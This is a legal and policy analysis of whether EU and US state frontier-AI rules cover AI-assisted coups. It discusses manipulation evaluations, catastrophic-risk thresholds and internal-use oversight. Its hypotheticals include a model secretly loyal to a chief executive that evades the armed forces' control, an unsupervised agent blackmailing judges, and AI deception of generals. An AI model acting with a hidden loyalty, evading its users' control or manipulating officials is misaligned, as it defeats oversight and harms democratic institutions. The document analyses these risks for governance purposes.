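Recitals explain why legislators adopted a law and what they intended. Kierans and colleagues describe the AI Act's recitals as "nonbinding but clarifying". A court can use recital 110 to choose between two meanings that the definition allows, but not to remove one of the definition's requirements. The recital is therefore good evidence that harm to democratic processes can be systemic, but the Commission must still show an effect on the Union market.

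The Code has less authority over the meaning of the Act. A recital of the Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited". It states that they do not create a presumption of conformity, a legal assumption that a company which follows the Code complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Hacker and colleagues had written a month earlier that signatories benefit from this presumption. Under the recital, providers can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate. Appendix 1.2 is therefore useful evidence of how experts understood the definition, but a court could disagree with it.

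Carey objects to giving the Code even this much influence. He argues that the Act defines systemic risk so loosely that its meaning is in practice decided by the Code's drafting process, which has over a thousand participants, including the companies whose models create the risk. Those companies also have the most technical expertise, so he expects the process to favour risks that they can measure. He cites an earlier draft that moved risks to fundamental rights from the mandatory list to an optional one.

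Power concentration is hard to assess, since no benchmark measures how much a model would help someone seize power. Companies can interpret the definition, but the Commission can reject their interpretation.

Commission guidelines show companies how the regulator intends to apply the law, but they don't bind the courts. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which covers developments up to July 2026, lists two sets of guidelines from 2026, a draft on classifying high-risk systems and one on transparency. Neither is about the meaning of systemic risk, so the 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are still the closest thing to official guidance on it. Their interpretation of high-impact capabilities makes it harder to argue that the officers' coup is covered, but it doesn't weaken the argument that the chief executive's model is.

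### Who could settle the meaning

The Commission will probably have to take a position first. The Omnibus confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so no national regulator can adopt a competing interpretation. The Commission could publish guidelines that include seizures of power among their examples, or find in an individual case that a provider should have treated the risk as systemic. It can also use delegated powers to adjust the computing threshold and benchmarks that determine which models the rules cover. But Carey notes that it can't use these powers to change essential elements of a law, which presumably include the definition of systemic risk.

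The scientific panel has a narrower role. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert", after which the Commission may classify a model as one with systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This procedure determines whether a provider has the extra duties, not whether those duties include assessing the risk of a coup, though an alert that discussed coups would make the risk difficult to ignore.

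Only the Court of Justice can give a final and binding interpretation. The question would most likely reach it through a challenge by a company that the Commission has fined, or whose model it has restricted, for failing to assess the risk. The General Court would hear the case first, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A national court could also refer the question if it came up in a private lawsuit. Either route could take years, and the first depends on the Commission acting against a provider. If the Commission never objects when companies don't assess the risk, they will have no decision to challenge and their own interpretation will stand.

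## How far the harmful-manipulation category reaches

A signatory that decides power concentration isn't a systemic risk must still assess the Code's four specified risks. Of these, harmful manipulation is the most closely related to politics. It covers lies told to voters or generals, but much of the work of a coup falls outside the category because it doesn't involve changing anyone's mind.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

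In Appendix 1.4 of the Code, the European Commission describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The appendix emphasises conversations with several exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect. According to the appendix, the capability to manipulate people in this way could undermine democratic processes.

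The appendix does not define who counts as a high-stakes decision-maker. A general or a constitutional judge surely does, and the head of an electoral commission probably does. A person's position at the time may matter more than rank. A colonel whose battalion guards parliament has a high-stakes decision to make on the night of a coup, even if he had none the week before. Ordinary soldiers are harder to place, because they are not senior and one regiment is hardly a large population.

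The meaning of "distortion" is also unclear. The definition includes persuasion, but an honest argument that changes a voter's mind doesn't obviously distort anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. By that test, a junta's false announcement that the president has fled is manipulation, and a candidate's sound argument for lower taxes is not. The Code's drafters may have meant "distortion" more broadly.

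The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) also finds the wording too vague. Its comment on the Code asked for more detail on electoral integrity and civic participation. It said that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, but Appendix 1.1 also refers to democratic processes.

### Which coup tasks fall under the specified risks

The table applies the Code's definitions to the main tasks in a seizure of power. It omits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because they matter only if the plotters use or threaten to use them.

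| Task | Harmful manipulation | Cyber offence or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sending false messages to millions of voters | Covered | Not covered |
| Deceiving a general or judge about the facts of a crisis | Covered | Not covered |
| Breaking into vote-counting computers or military networks | Not covered | Cyber offence, if the attack is large and sophisticated enough |
| Planning which buildings to seize and when | Not covered | Not covered |
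| Arranging transport, fuel and communications | Not covered | Not covered |
| Watching opponents | Only if used to target messages at them | Cyber offence, if it involves large-scale hacking |
| Replacing soldiers or officials who would refuse orders | Not covered | Not covered while the model obeys the plotter |
| Drafting decrees and legal pretexts | Only if meant to deceive the public or a decision-maker | Not covered |

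Legal pretexts are the most debatable case of harmful manipulation. Suppose an incumbent asks a model for the best argument that emergency powers let him postpone an election, then presents it to the constitutional court. The judges are high-stakes decision-makers, and the argument is meant to persuade them. But lawyers routinely make aggressive arguments, and this one would be hard to call a distortion unless it invented precedents or concealed facts.

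The category also covers less of a coup as AI becomes more capable. Plotters who need a general's troops must persuade or deceive the general, but they don't have to do either if AI can replace the troops, as Forethought fears it could.

The cyber offence category covers some of what the harmful-manipulation category leaves out. The Code defines cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. An attack on a country's vote-counting computers or its army's automated systems would probably qualify, but hacking one official's email account would not.

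Loss of control is a poor fit for the compliant machine. The Code defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and a model that carries out a usurper's every order is under reliable human direction. A lawyer could reply that "humans" should mean the people entitled to give the orders, and that parliament and the courts have lost control. The definition also mentions misalignment with human values as a possible cause, and a model that helps to abolish elections could be called misaligned, but somebody must still have lost the ability to direct it. The other causes are mostly things a model does for itself, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. A model with a secret loyalty is a closer fit, since everyone except the person it serves has lost reliable control.

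### Evidence that AI can out-persuade people

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from a June 2026 preprint that its authors have since revised and retitled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

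The human persuaders included 132 randomly chosen laypeople, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.6 more than the tournament performers, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 8.2 more than the randomly chosen laypeople.

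The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved.

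Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. This matters for the stolen election, because a campaign that doesn't care about accuracy might lose little by lying. It also exposes a difficulty in the Code's definition, because it is unclear whether a model that wins people over with a flood of mostly accurate facts has distorted their beliefs or informed them.

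### What the experiments say about elections

A lead of several points over skilled persuaders would matter in a close election if it carried over to votes, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether it does. They measured opinions on policies and, in the fourth experiment, donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per participant and canvassers by 7 pence. A donation is more than a change of opinion, but giving away part of a small bonus is very different from choosing a government. They also cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information, which changed opinions most, were less effective at producing political action.

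Experiments by Lin and others in the United States, Canada and Poland are more directly relevant to elections. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lin and others found that AI could persuade voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. However, voters whose stated preferences change may not vote differently.

Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. This offers limited reassurance, because a campaign could hold its conversations in the last days before the vote, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect remains after a week.

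Reaching voters may be the greater obstacle. The participants were paid, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign persuaded one voter in a hundred to have such a conversation, and a tenth of those changed their vote, it would gain one voter in a thousand. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a persuasive model doesn't by itself make a stolen election likely. A campaign could improve its odds by concentrating on a few close districts or talking to the same people repeatedly, though the experiments did not test whether repetition strengthens the effect.

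Opposing campaigns could use the same AI, which might cancel out the advantage. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give power to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. A developer that let its model argue well for one party and badly for the other could influence an election without sending any messages itself. This would clearly be power concentration, and probably harmful manipulation too if the company concealed it.

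The experiments provide very little evidence about deceiving a general or a judge, because the participants were members of the public talking to strangers about policy, with nothing at stake. A general in a crisis has staff, other sources of information and colleagues to telephone, which should make deception harder. But plotters might have a model imitate someone the general trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but they did not test impersonation.

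### How developers test for manipulation

Of the three developers compared here, Google has published the most thorough tests. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an exploratory critical capability level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its experiments with human participants as the foundation for testing its models.

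Akbulut and colleagues report nine such experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards.

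On public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards at strengthening people's existing views and getting them to agree to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate money. The version told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but was not significantly more persuasive. A developer that only counted manipulative techniques could therefore misjudge how much influence its model has. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a test on British volunteers may be a poor guide to voters elsewhere.

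Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This reasoning is sound for propaganda, which journalists and opponents have time to answer, but much less convincing for a false order sent to a commander during a coup.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes election interference and influence operations in its definition of harmful manipulation. Unlike the Code, it doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers, so it is less clear that deceiving a general would count. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three specified risks but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. The framework has three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, although the Code requires tiers for all four. The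 document is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often addresses manipulation better than testing before release. This is plausible for influence operations, since the danger depends on who sends the messages and how many people receive them. Monitoring would be less useful against a single deception of a judge or general, because the request to the AI might look like ordinary help with a letter and the deception could do its damage within hours.

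xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a much simpler test, a game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a codeword without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small xAI model, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. That conclusion is doubtful. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used as persuaders, and as a group those models beat every kind of human expert they faced. A model can evidently be bad at a word game and still be good at changing people's minds.

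None of the tests that Google and xAI describe in these documents involves officials or the taking of political power, and OpenAI's framework describes no manipulation test. Other developers may test for this, and these three may do so in unpublished work.

The Code's signatories could develop such a test together in the taskforce convened by the Commission. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the taskforce has discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI content. Those examples mainly fit manipulation of large populations, but the definition already includes decision-makers, so the taskforce could add a scenario about them without amending the Code. Retired officers and judges might take part in a simulated constitutional crisis, with some receiving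 false advice from a model and others from a skilled human adviser. Researchers would then compare how many in each group accepted an unlawful order as lawful.

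## Deaths, dollars and listed crimes in the US state laws

The EU definition of systemic risk is loose enough that a lawyer could argue it covers a bloodless coup. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk much more narrowly. Their laws require a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, caused by a model doing at least one of the things the law lists. Seizing power is not on the list, so a coup counts only if it causes enough harm and the model does something that is listed.

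### The harm test and the conduct test

The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, combines two tests. The harm test requires "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and loss, in a single incident.

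The conduct test requires the incident to involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- **Weapons:** giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Enumerated crimes:** carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
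- **Evasion:** escaping the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons clause covers a model that helps people act rather than acting itself. A model that gives expert advice on releasing nerve gas meets the conduct test even though humans do the rest, but a model that gives equally expert advice on capturing a capital city does not.

An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. A later version merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes that narrowed the bill.

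The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. This exclusion would probably cover general advice on staging a coup, since Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968, but probably not a plan to seize a particular capital with particular troops. The other exclusions are for lawful federal activity and for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

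The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same two tests and the same exclusions in almost the same words. Before its March 2026 amendment, New York's act instead covered "critical harm", which required death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework duty begins a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

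Identical wording may still produce different results, because each state defines listed crimes such as extortion, assault and theft in its own criminal code. None of the three laws specifies which code applies, though a court would probably start with its own state's.

### Four test cases

The table applies both tests to the first four test cases. It omits the slow entrenchment, which involves no single incident.

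| Case | Harm test | Conduct test | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers' coup | Fails on the facts, though a similar coup could kill more than 50 people | Fails, because the model advises and the officers act | No |
| The chief executive's model | Passes if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries | Arguable, if the armed forces' systems act unsupervised or escape their user's control | Possibly |
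| The compliant machine | Passes if the systems use force against a large crowd | Probably fails, because the head of government directs the systems | Probably not |
| The stolen election | Probably fails, because changing a vote count injures nobody and destroys little | Passes if the AI breaks into the computers unsupervised | Probably not |

A developer has to apply these tests before anything has happened. The officers in the test case took power without killing anyone, but that does not rule out the risk under the harm test, because the developer has to ask whether another coup planned with its model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The conduct test is harder to meet, because the officers' coup would not meet it even if hundreds of people died.

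### Two coups with casualties

Suppose some army units resist the officers, and the fighting seriously injures twelve people and does $300 million in damage. The harm test requires at least 51 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so the coup meets neither threshold, and the two partial amounts can't be combined to meet the test. A risk of harm on this scale fails the test whatever the model does.

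Now suppose the fighting seriously injures 60 people and does the same damage. The casualties alone meet the harm test, although the coup would have failed New York's original test. But if the officers choose the targets and give the orders, the model has not committed a listed crime without meaningful human oversight, helped with a listed kind of weapon, or escaped anyone's control. The coup therefore fails the conduct test and is not a catastrophic risk.

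The result changes if the officers tell armed drones running on a frontier model to capture a barracks, and the drones injure the same 60 people without meaningful human supervision. That conduct would be assault if a human had committed it, so the coup now meets both tests, even though the casualties, the damage and the new government are the same.

A company could argue that the officers were still overseeing the drones, since the drones would be acting on a human's instructions. But giving an instruction at the start isn't the same as supervising what follows. The statutes do not define "meaningful", and a court might find that someone who sets a goal and then stops watching exercises no meaningful oversight. That reading would also cover the compliant machine if the head of government ordered the systems to keep him in office and left every decision about force to them, but not if he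 approved each use of force.

A developer whose model can run drones unsupervised may therefore have to consider violence of this kind, but it could do so without considering coups. Requiring a human's approval before the drones fire would reduce the risk of unsupervised assault, but a usurper could give that approval himself.

### How often coups kill

The harm test excludes fewer coups if plotters often cause heavy casualties. Political scientists have counted coups more thoroughly than their victims. Powell and Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), a widely used dataset, lists 457 attempts, of which about half succeeded. Their definition does not require violence, and the dataset records whether each attempt succeeded, not how many people died. The University of Illinois's Cline Center also includes self-coups in its dataset. It records what happened to the targeted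 leader, such as death, arrest or exile, but readers can infer little from this about casualties among everyone else.

De Bruin's *Will There Be Blood?* (2019) examines data on deaths in nearly 400 coup attempts since 1950. The death toll ranges from none to hundreds. Death counts alone will understate how many coups pass the harm test, because the test also includes serious injuries.

Recent coups show the same variation. The Thai army in 2014 and the Gabonese army in 2023 took power with few or no reported deaths. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, in what many people regard as an attempted self-coup. Within hours, legislators voted to end martial law, and nobody died. The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 killed more than 240 people and wounded about 2,000.

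In Myanmar, the army detained the elected leaders in February 2021 with little bloodshed, then killed thousands of people over the following years as it suppressed resistance. Deaths on the day of a coup would clearly count towards the threshold of 50, but a company could argue that deaths months later came from separate incidents. If accepted, that argument would exclude most of the harm in a case like Myanmar's.

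Whether a risk of heavy casualties is "material" also depends on how likely the model is to help with a coup. Suppose, using invented figures, that one coup in five causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that a company estimates a 1 in 100 chance that its model will materially contribute to a coup. The chance that the model contributes to a coup that passes the harm test is then 1 in 500. The laws do not say how likely a risk must be to count as material, so the company could dismiss a 1 in 500 risk as too small. A regulator could reply that the company would not dismiss the same chance of a biological attack with as many victims.

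AI might also make coups less deadly. Much of the killing in a coup happens when people resist, and a garrison surrounded by thousands of drones may surrender without a fight. Plotters with better AI could then be more likely to succeed and less likely to cause the harm that the laws cover.

### Extortion of officials

Plotters may threaten judges, generals and election officials to get what they need. Suppose an AI agent, working without supervision, searches stolen emails for secrets and threatens to expose several judges unless they uphold an emergency decree. California's Penal Code defines extortion to include obtaining an official act from a public officer through the wrongful use of force or fear, so the agent's conduct would probably meet the state's conduct test.

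New York law treats extortion as a way of stealing property. Forcing a public servant to violate a duty is a separate crime there, coercion, which is not on the list. Illinois prosecutes many such threats as intimidation, which isn't on the list either. If courts use their own states' criminal codes, the same blackmail could meet the conduct test in California but not in New York or Illinois.

The blackmail must also lead to enough harm, and a judge's ruling does not by itself injure anyone or destroy property. The argument for coverage is stronger if the agent blackmails a commander who then opens an army base to the plotters, and 60 people die in the fighting. The deaths must arise from an incident involving the extortion, and that connection seems close enough, though a company could reply that they arose from the soldiers' decision to fight.

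### Attacks on election computers

None of the three laws defines "cyberattack", but an AI that breaks into vote-counting computers without supervision carries one out in any ordinary sense of the word. The harm test is harder to meet. If a voting machine cost, say, $5,000 to replace, attackers would have to ruin more than 200,000 of them to do over $1 billion in damage, and plotters who want to win an election by fraud need the machines to keep working.

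The definition of property includes intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that the altered vote records count as damaged property. But those records have no obvious market price. A state could claim the cost of restoring them, or even of repeating the election, but the harm test counts damage to property and loss of property, which may not include every resulting public expense.

The laws are more likely to cover cyberattacks that endanger lives. For example, plotters might use an unsupervised AI to cut off a capital's electricity while they arrest the government. If a prolonged blackout could foreseeably kill more than 50 hospital patients, the risk would pass both tests. The developer would then have to guard against attacks on the power grid, but could ignore attacks that only changed votes.

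### Whether plotters take "property"

Anyone who captures a national government gains control of its treasury, land and central bank reserves, which are usually worth far more than $1 billion. One could argue that the rightful government has lost this property, and that nearly every successful coup therefore meets the harm test. The definition doesn't require property to be private, and intangible property presumably includes money in a bank account.

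This argument is weak because the state normally owns these reserves both before and after a coup, which changes only who gives orders in the state's name. The harm test would be easier to satisfy if the new rulers moved $2 billion of the reserves into their own accounts. Even then, the transfer would count as a listed crime only if an AI carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

The office itself probably isn't property either. In *Taylor v. Beckham* (1900), a case about a disputed election for governor of Kentucky, the US Supreme Court held that a public office was not property protected by the Fourteenth Amendment. That ruling doesn't determine what "property" means in these statutes, but a court would probably reason the same way.

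A coup can also destroy wealth by frightening investors. All three laws exclude losses in the value of equity, so a $100 billion fall in share prices would not count. The laws do not mention government bonds or the currency. A lawyer could argue that the exception for shares would be unnecessary unless a fall in market value could otherwise count as a loss of property. On that reading, a $1 billion fall in the value of the country's bonds might pass the harm test. A court could equally see the exception as a precaution and hold that investors who still own their bonds have not lost any property.

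### Whether a secretly loyal model evades its user

The best argument that the laws cover the chief executive's model relies on the evasion clause. Unlike the list of crimes, this clause doesn't require the model to act without human oversight. Suppose the armed forces buy AI systems from the company and, on the day of the coup, the systems ignore military commanders and obey the chief executive. The armed forces, as the user, have then lost control of the systems. Because the clause refers to the "developer or user", it should be enough that the model evades the control of one of them.

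A company could object that developers routinely train models to refuse some user requests. If every refusal counted as evasion, ordinary safety training would make a model meet the conduct test. "Evading" must therefore mean something narrower, and secrecy is a sensible criterion. It excludes open refusals, where the user knows that the model will not comply, but covers this case, where the armed forces do not know that their systems are loyal to someone else.

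The company could also argue that the clause covers only models that escape human control. One of the findings at the start of California's act gives this some support, because it lists "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks. But the same finding refers to malicious uses as well as malfunctions, and courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Third, the company could argue that the chief executive is himself a user, since no law defines "user". That is less convincing, because the armed forces bought the systems and were supposed to command them.

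If the broader reading is correct, the chief executive's model meets the conduct test, and whether it poses a catastrophic risk depends on the harm test. The company would have to assess the risk if it could foresee the systems killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people who resisted, but not if it could reasonably expect everyone to surrender.

The model's size could also matter, because the conduct test requires a *frontier* model to evade the armed forces' control. A military drone may run on a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model might fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Cooley, New York's original act treated models distilled from frontier models as frontier models, but the amendment removed this provision. The large model's own conduct could still meet the test, for example if it broke into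 military networks unsupervised.

California's whistleblower rules cover more models. They repeat the definition of catastrophic risk but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model", which has no computing threshold. An employee responsible for assessing safety risks might therefore be protected when reporting a secret loyalty in the small model, if that model is general enough to be a foundation model. The company's published framework would still not have to cover it.

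### Who reviews the definitions

California's yearly review of definitions, first due by January 1, 2027, leaves out "catastrophic risk". According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the review covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state's Department of Technology therefore has to advise on which models and companies the law should apply to, but not on which harms it should apply to.

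The department must first assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, and that assessment could mention AI-enabled coups. Academics and others can also give the department their views. But the legislature designed the review for questions about the law's scope, such as the ones the department must consider about whether companies can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check.

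The reviews in New York and Illinois are broader. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year from January 1, 2028, and can recommend updates to any part of the act. The Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from January 1, 2029. Either body could propose adding seizures of power to the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's office can also make rules to implement the act, a power that Cooley says the agency administering California's law lacks. A rule might clarify what "cyberattack" or "user" means. If the office stated that a model with a secret loyalty evades its user's control, a developer in New York could no longer easily leave such models out of its framework, as long as the harm test was also met. A rule that removed the harm test or added a crime to the list would probably exceed the office's authority, because the legislature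 wrote the test and the list into the statute.

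## When the developer or its leaders are the ones seeking power

All of these laws rely on developers to assess their own models. In the chief executive's case, the developer's leader is plotting to take over the government with a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The laws can restrain him only if they cover unreleased models and somebody he doesn't control can check what he does.

The most dangerous models may well be unreleased. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and to never release some of them in order to stay ahead of competitors. The internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers use. Outsiders know very little about how companies use such models, so it is hard to say how close any company is to the situation in the test case.

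### Internal use under the three state laws

The American laws apply whether or not a model is released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and a catastrophic risk can arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. New York and Illinois have copied both requirements almost word for word.

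All three states also require companies to send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, but the details differ by state.

| State | Who receives the summaries | Who can set a different schedule | Express power to share summaries with other government bodies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | The developer, if the schedule is reasonable and it gives written notice | No | State of California |
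| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer, with the office's agreement | Yes | New York State Senate |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The developer, with the agency's agreement | No | Illinois General Assembly |

The Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, but the duty to send summaries has no separate start date, so it appears to apply when the act takes effect in January 2027.

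These duties would reveal little about a plot. They cover only risks that meet the statutory thresholds for casualties or damage, and the company writes the summaries itself. The only example of an internal risk in the three laws is a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company could study that risk thoroughly without considering whether its chief executive might circumvent those mechanisms. The word "including" before the example shows that other internal risks count too, but the laws don't mention circumvention by executives.

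A chief executive who secretly uses his company's model for his own ends is probably still engaged in "internal use". He is using the model on the company's computers, with access that the company gave him. The company might argue that the use is not internal because he isn't acting for the company, but this argument is weak because the laws do not limit internal use to authorised purposes.

The public would learn even less than state officials. Companies must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but all three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Before California passed its law, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most uses of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. The three states ruled out that reading and wrote separate, confidential duties for internal use. A company could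 therefore use a model internally for years without publishing anything about that model.

### A model that never reaches the European market

European law is less clear about unreleased models. Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from development and use, but a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. The most likely reading of these provisions together is that a company must account for the risks of development once it markets the model. On that reading, the duty might not arise at all for a model the company never releases.

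Recital 97 makes this less certain. It says the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could take this to mean every such model, released or not. A company could reply that a recital can't create a duty that isn't in the articles, and that the same recital excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

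The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models cover some internal uses of a model. They treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. They also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so versions the company later develops from that run count as the same model.

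If the chief executive's model is a version of one the company already sells in Europe, with the safeguards removed and the loyalty added, the company's duties for the released model should also cover the secret version. The Code supports this because it requires a Model Report to describe the versions a company uses as well as those it sells, including differences in their safeguards.

If the model is entirely new, coverage depends on how the company uses it. A model that writes most of the code for the company's European products is arguably essential to them, but one that only advises the chief executive in private is not. If he runs that model on American servers to plan a takeover in Washington, it may not affect anyone's rights in the EU until the plan succeeds.

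A signatory to the Code has promised more than the Act clearly requires. Under the European Commission's text, signatories must assess risks, and proceed only if they are acceptable, both before and after release. However, the full assessment and the Model Report are due only when a company is about to place a model on the market. The AI Office might still learn of a secret model from the report on a released one. That report must outline how the company plans to develop the released model over the next six months, including which other AI models it will use. If the secret model were being used to develop the released model, the chief executive would have to disclose it or leave it out of the report.

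### The chief executive as the person who approves the assessment

Even where the duties apply, the chief executive may control how the company carries them out. The state laws require frameworks to cover "internal governance practices", but they do not specify who must approve an assessment. A company could let its chief executive set the risk thresholds, accept the results and edit the summaries that go to the state.

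The penalties would not deter a leader who expects to control the government soon, either. They fall on the company, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue.

The Code does more to divide authority. Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks from day to day.
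- **Support and monitoring:** helping to manage the risks and checking how this is done, including by conducting risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** telling the board, or another independent body, whether the system works.

A signatory is presumed to comply if it gives oversight to a board committee or an independent body, and ownership to the executives who run research or products. Monitoring must go to an executive who does not run either, such as a chief risk officer, and assurance to someone like the head of internal audit. A chief executive who directs research therefore could not also do the monitoring. To seize power, he would have to deceive or win over several people whose roles give each of them a reason to ask questions.

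But a signatory may propose another way to comply. The chief risk officer and head of audit will usually depend on the chief executive for their jobs. The Code mentions "sufficient independence" for risk staff only as an example of a healthy risk culture, and it doesn't stop him from dismissing them. The board can dismiss him, unless he controls enough votes to replace the board. He may also keep the final decision to proceed, because the Code treats a Model Report as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

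New York and Illinois will collect some information about who controls a developer. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least half. A founder who owned 20% of a public company's shares but held most of the votes might therefore not be listed.

The access limits and internal oversight board that Stix and colleagues recommend would divide authority more strictly. If a company applied them to its chief executive, he would need permission to use the model without restrictions. Few chief executives need such access to do their job. No law requires this arrangement, and a chief executive who adopted it voluntarily could also abolish it.

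### Insider threats and authorised access

The Code's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and gives "senior management" as an example of such insiders. Signatories must state which threats their security protects against, and these must include insider threats. The required measures include background checks on people who can access unreleased model weights, staff training to recognise and report insider threats, periodic integrity testing of personnel, and checks of training data for signs of tampering.

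However, these measures belong to a commitment about unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. The chief executive in the test case steals nothing and has permission to use the model. Some of the measures might even help him. For example, the Code requires signatories to limit how many people have the least restricted kind of access to unreleased weights, and a company where only the chief executive had such access would easily meet that requirement.

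Checking the training data is more promising, because the Code links it to sabotage of a model's training, which an authorised person can commit. If a model has been trained to be loyal to the chief executive, examples that reward obedience to him might be visible in the data. But the check works only if the people doing it can examine everything and report to someone other than him.

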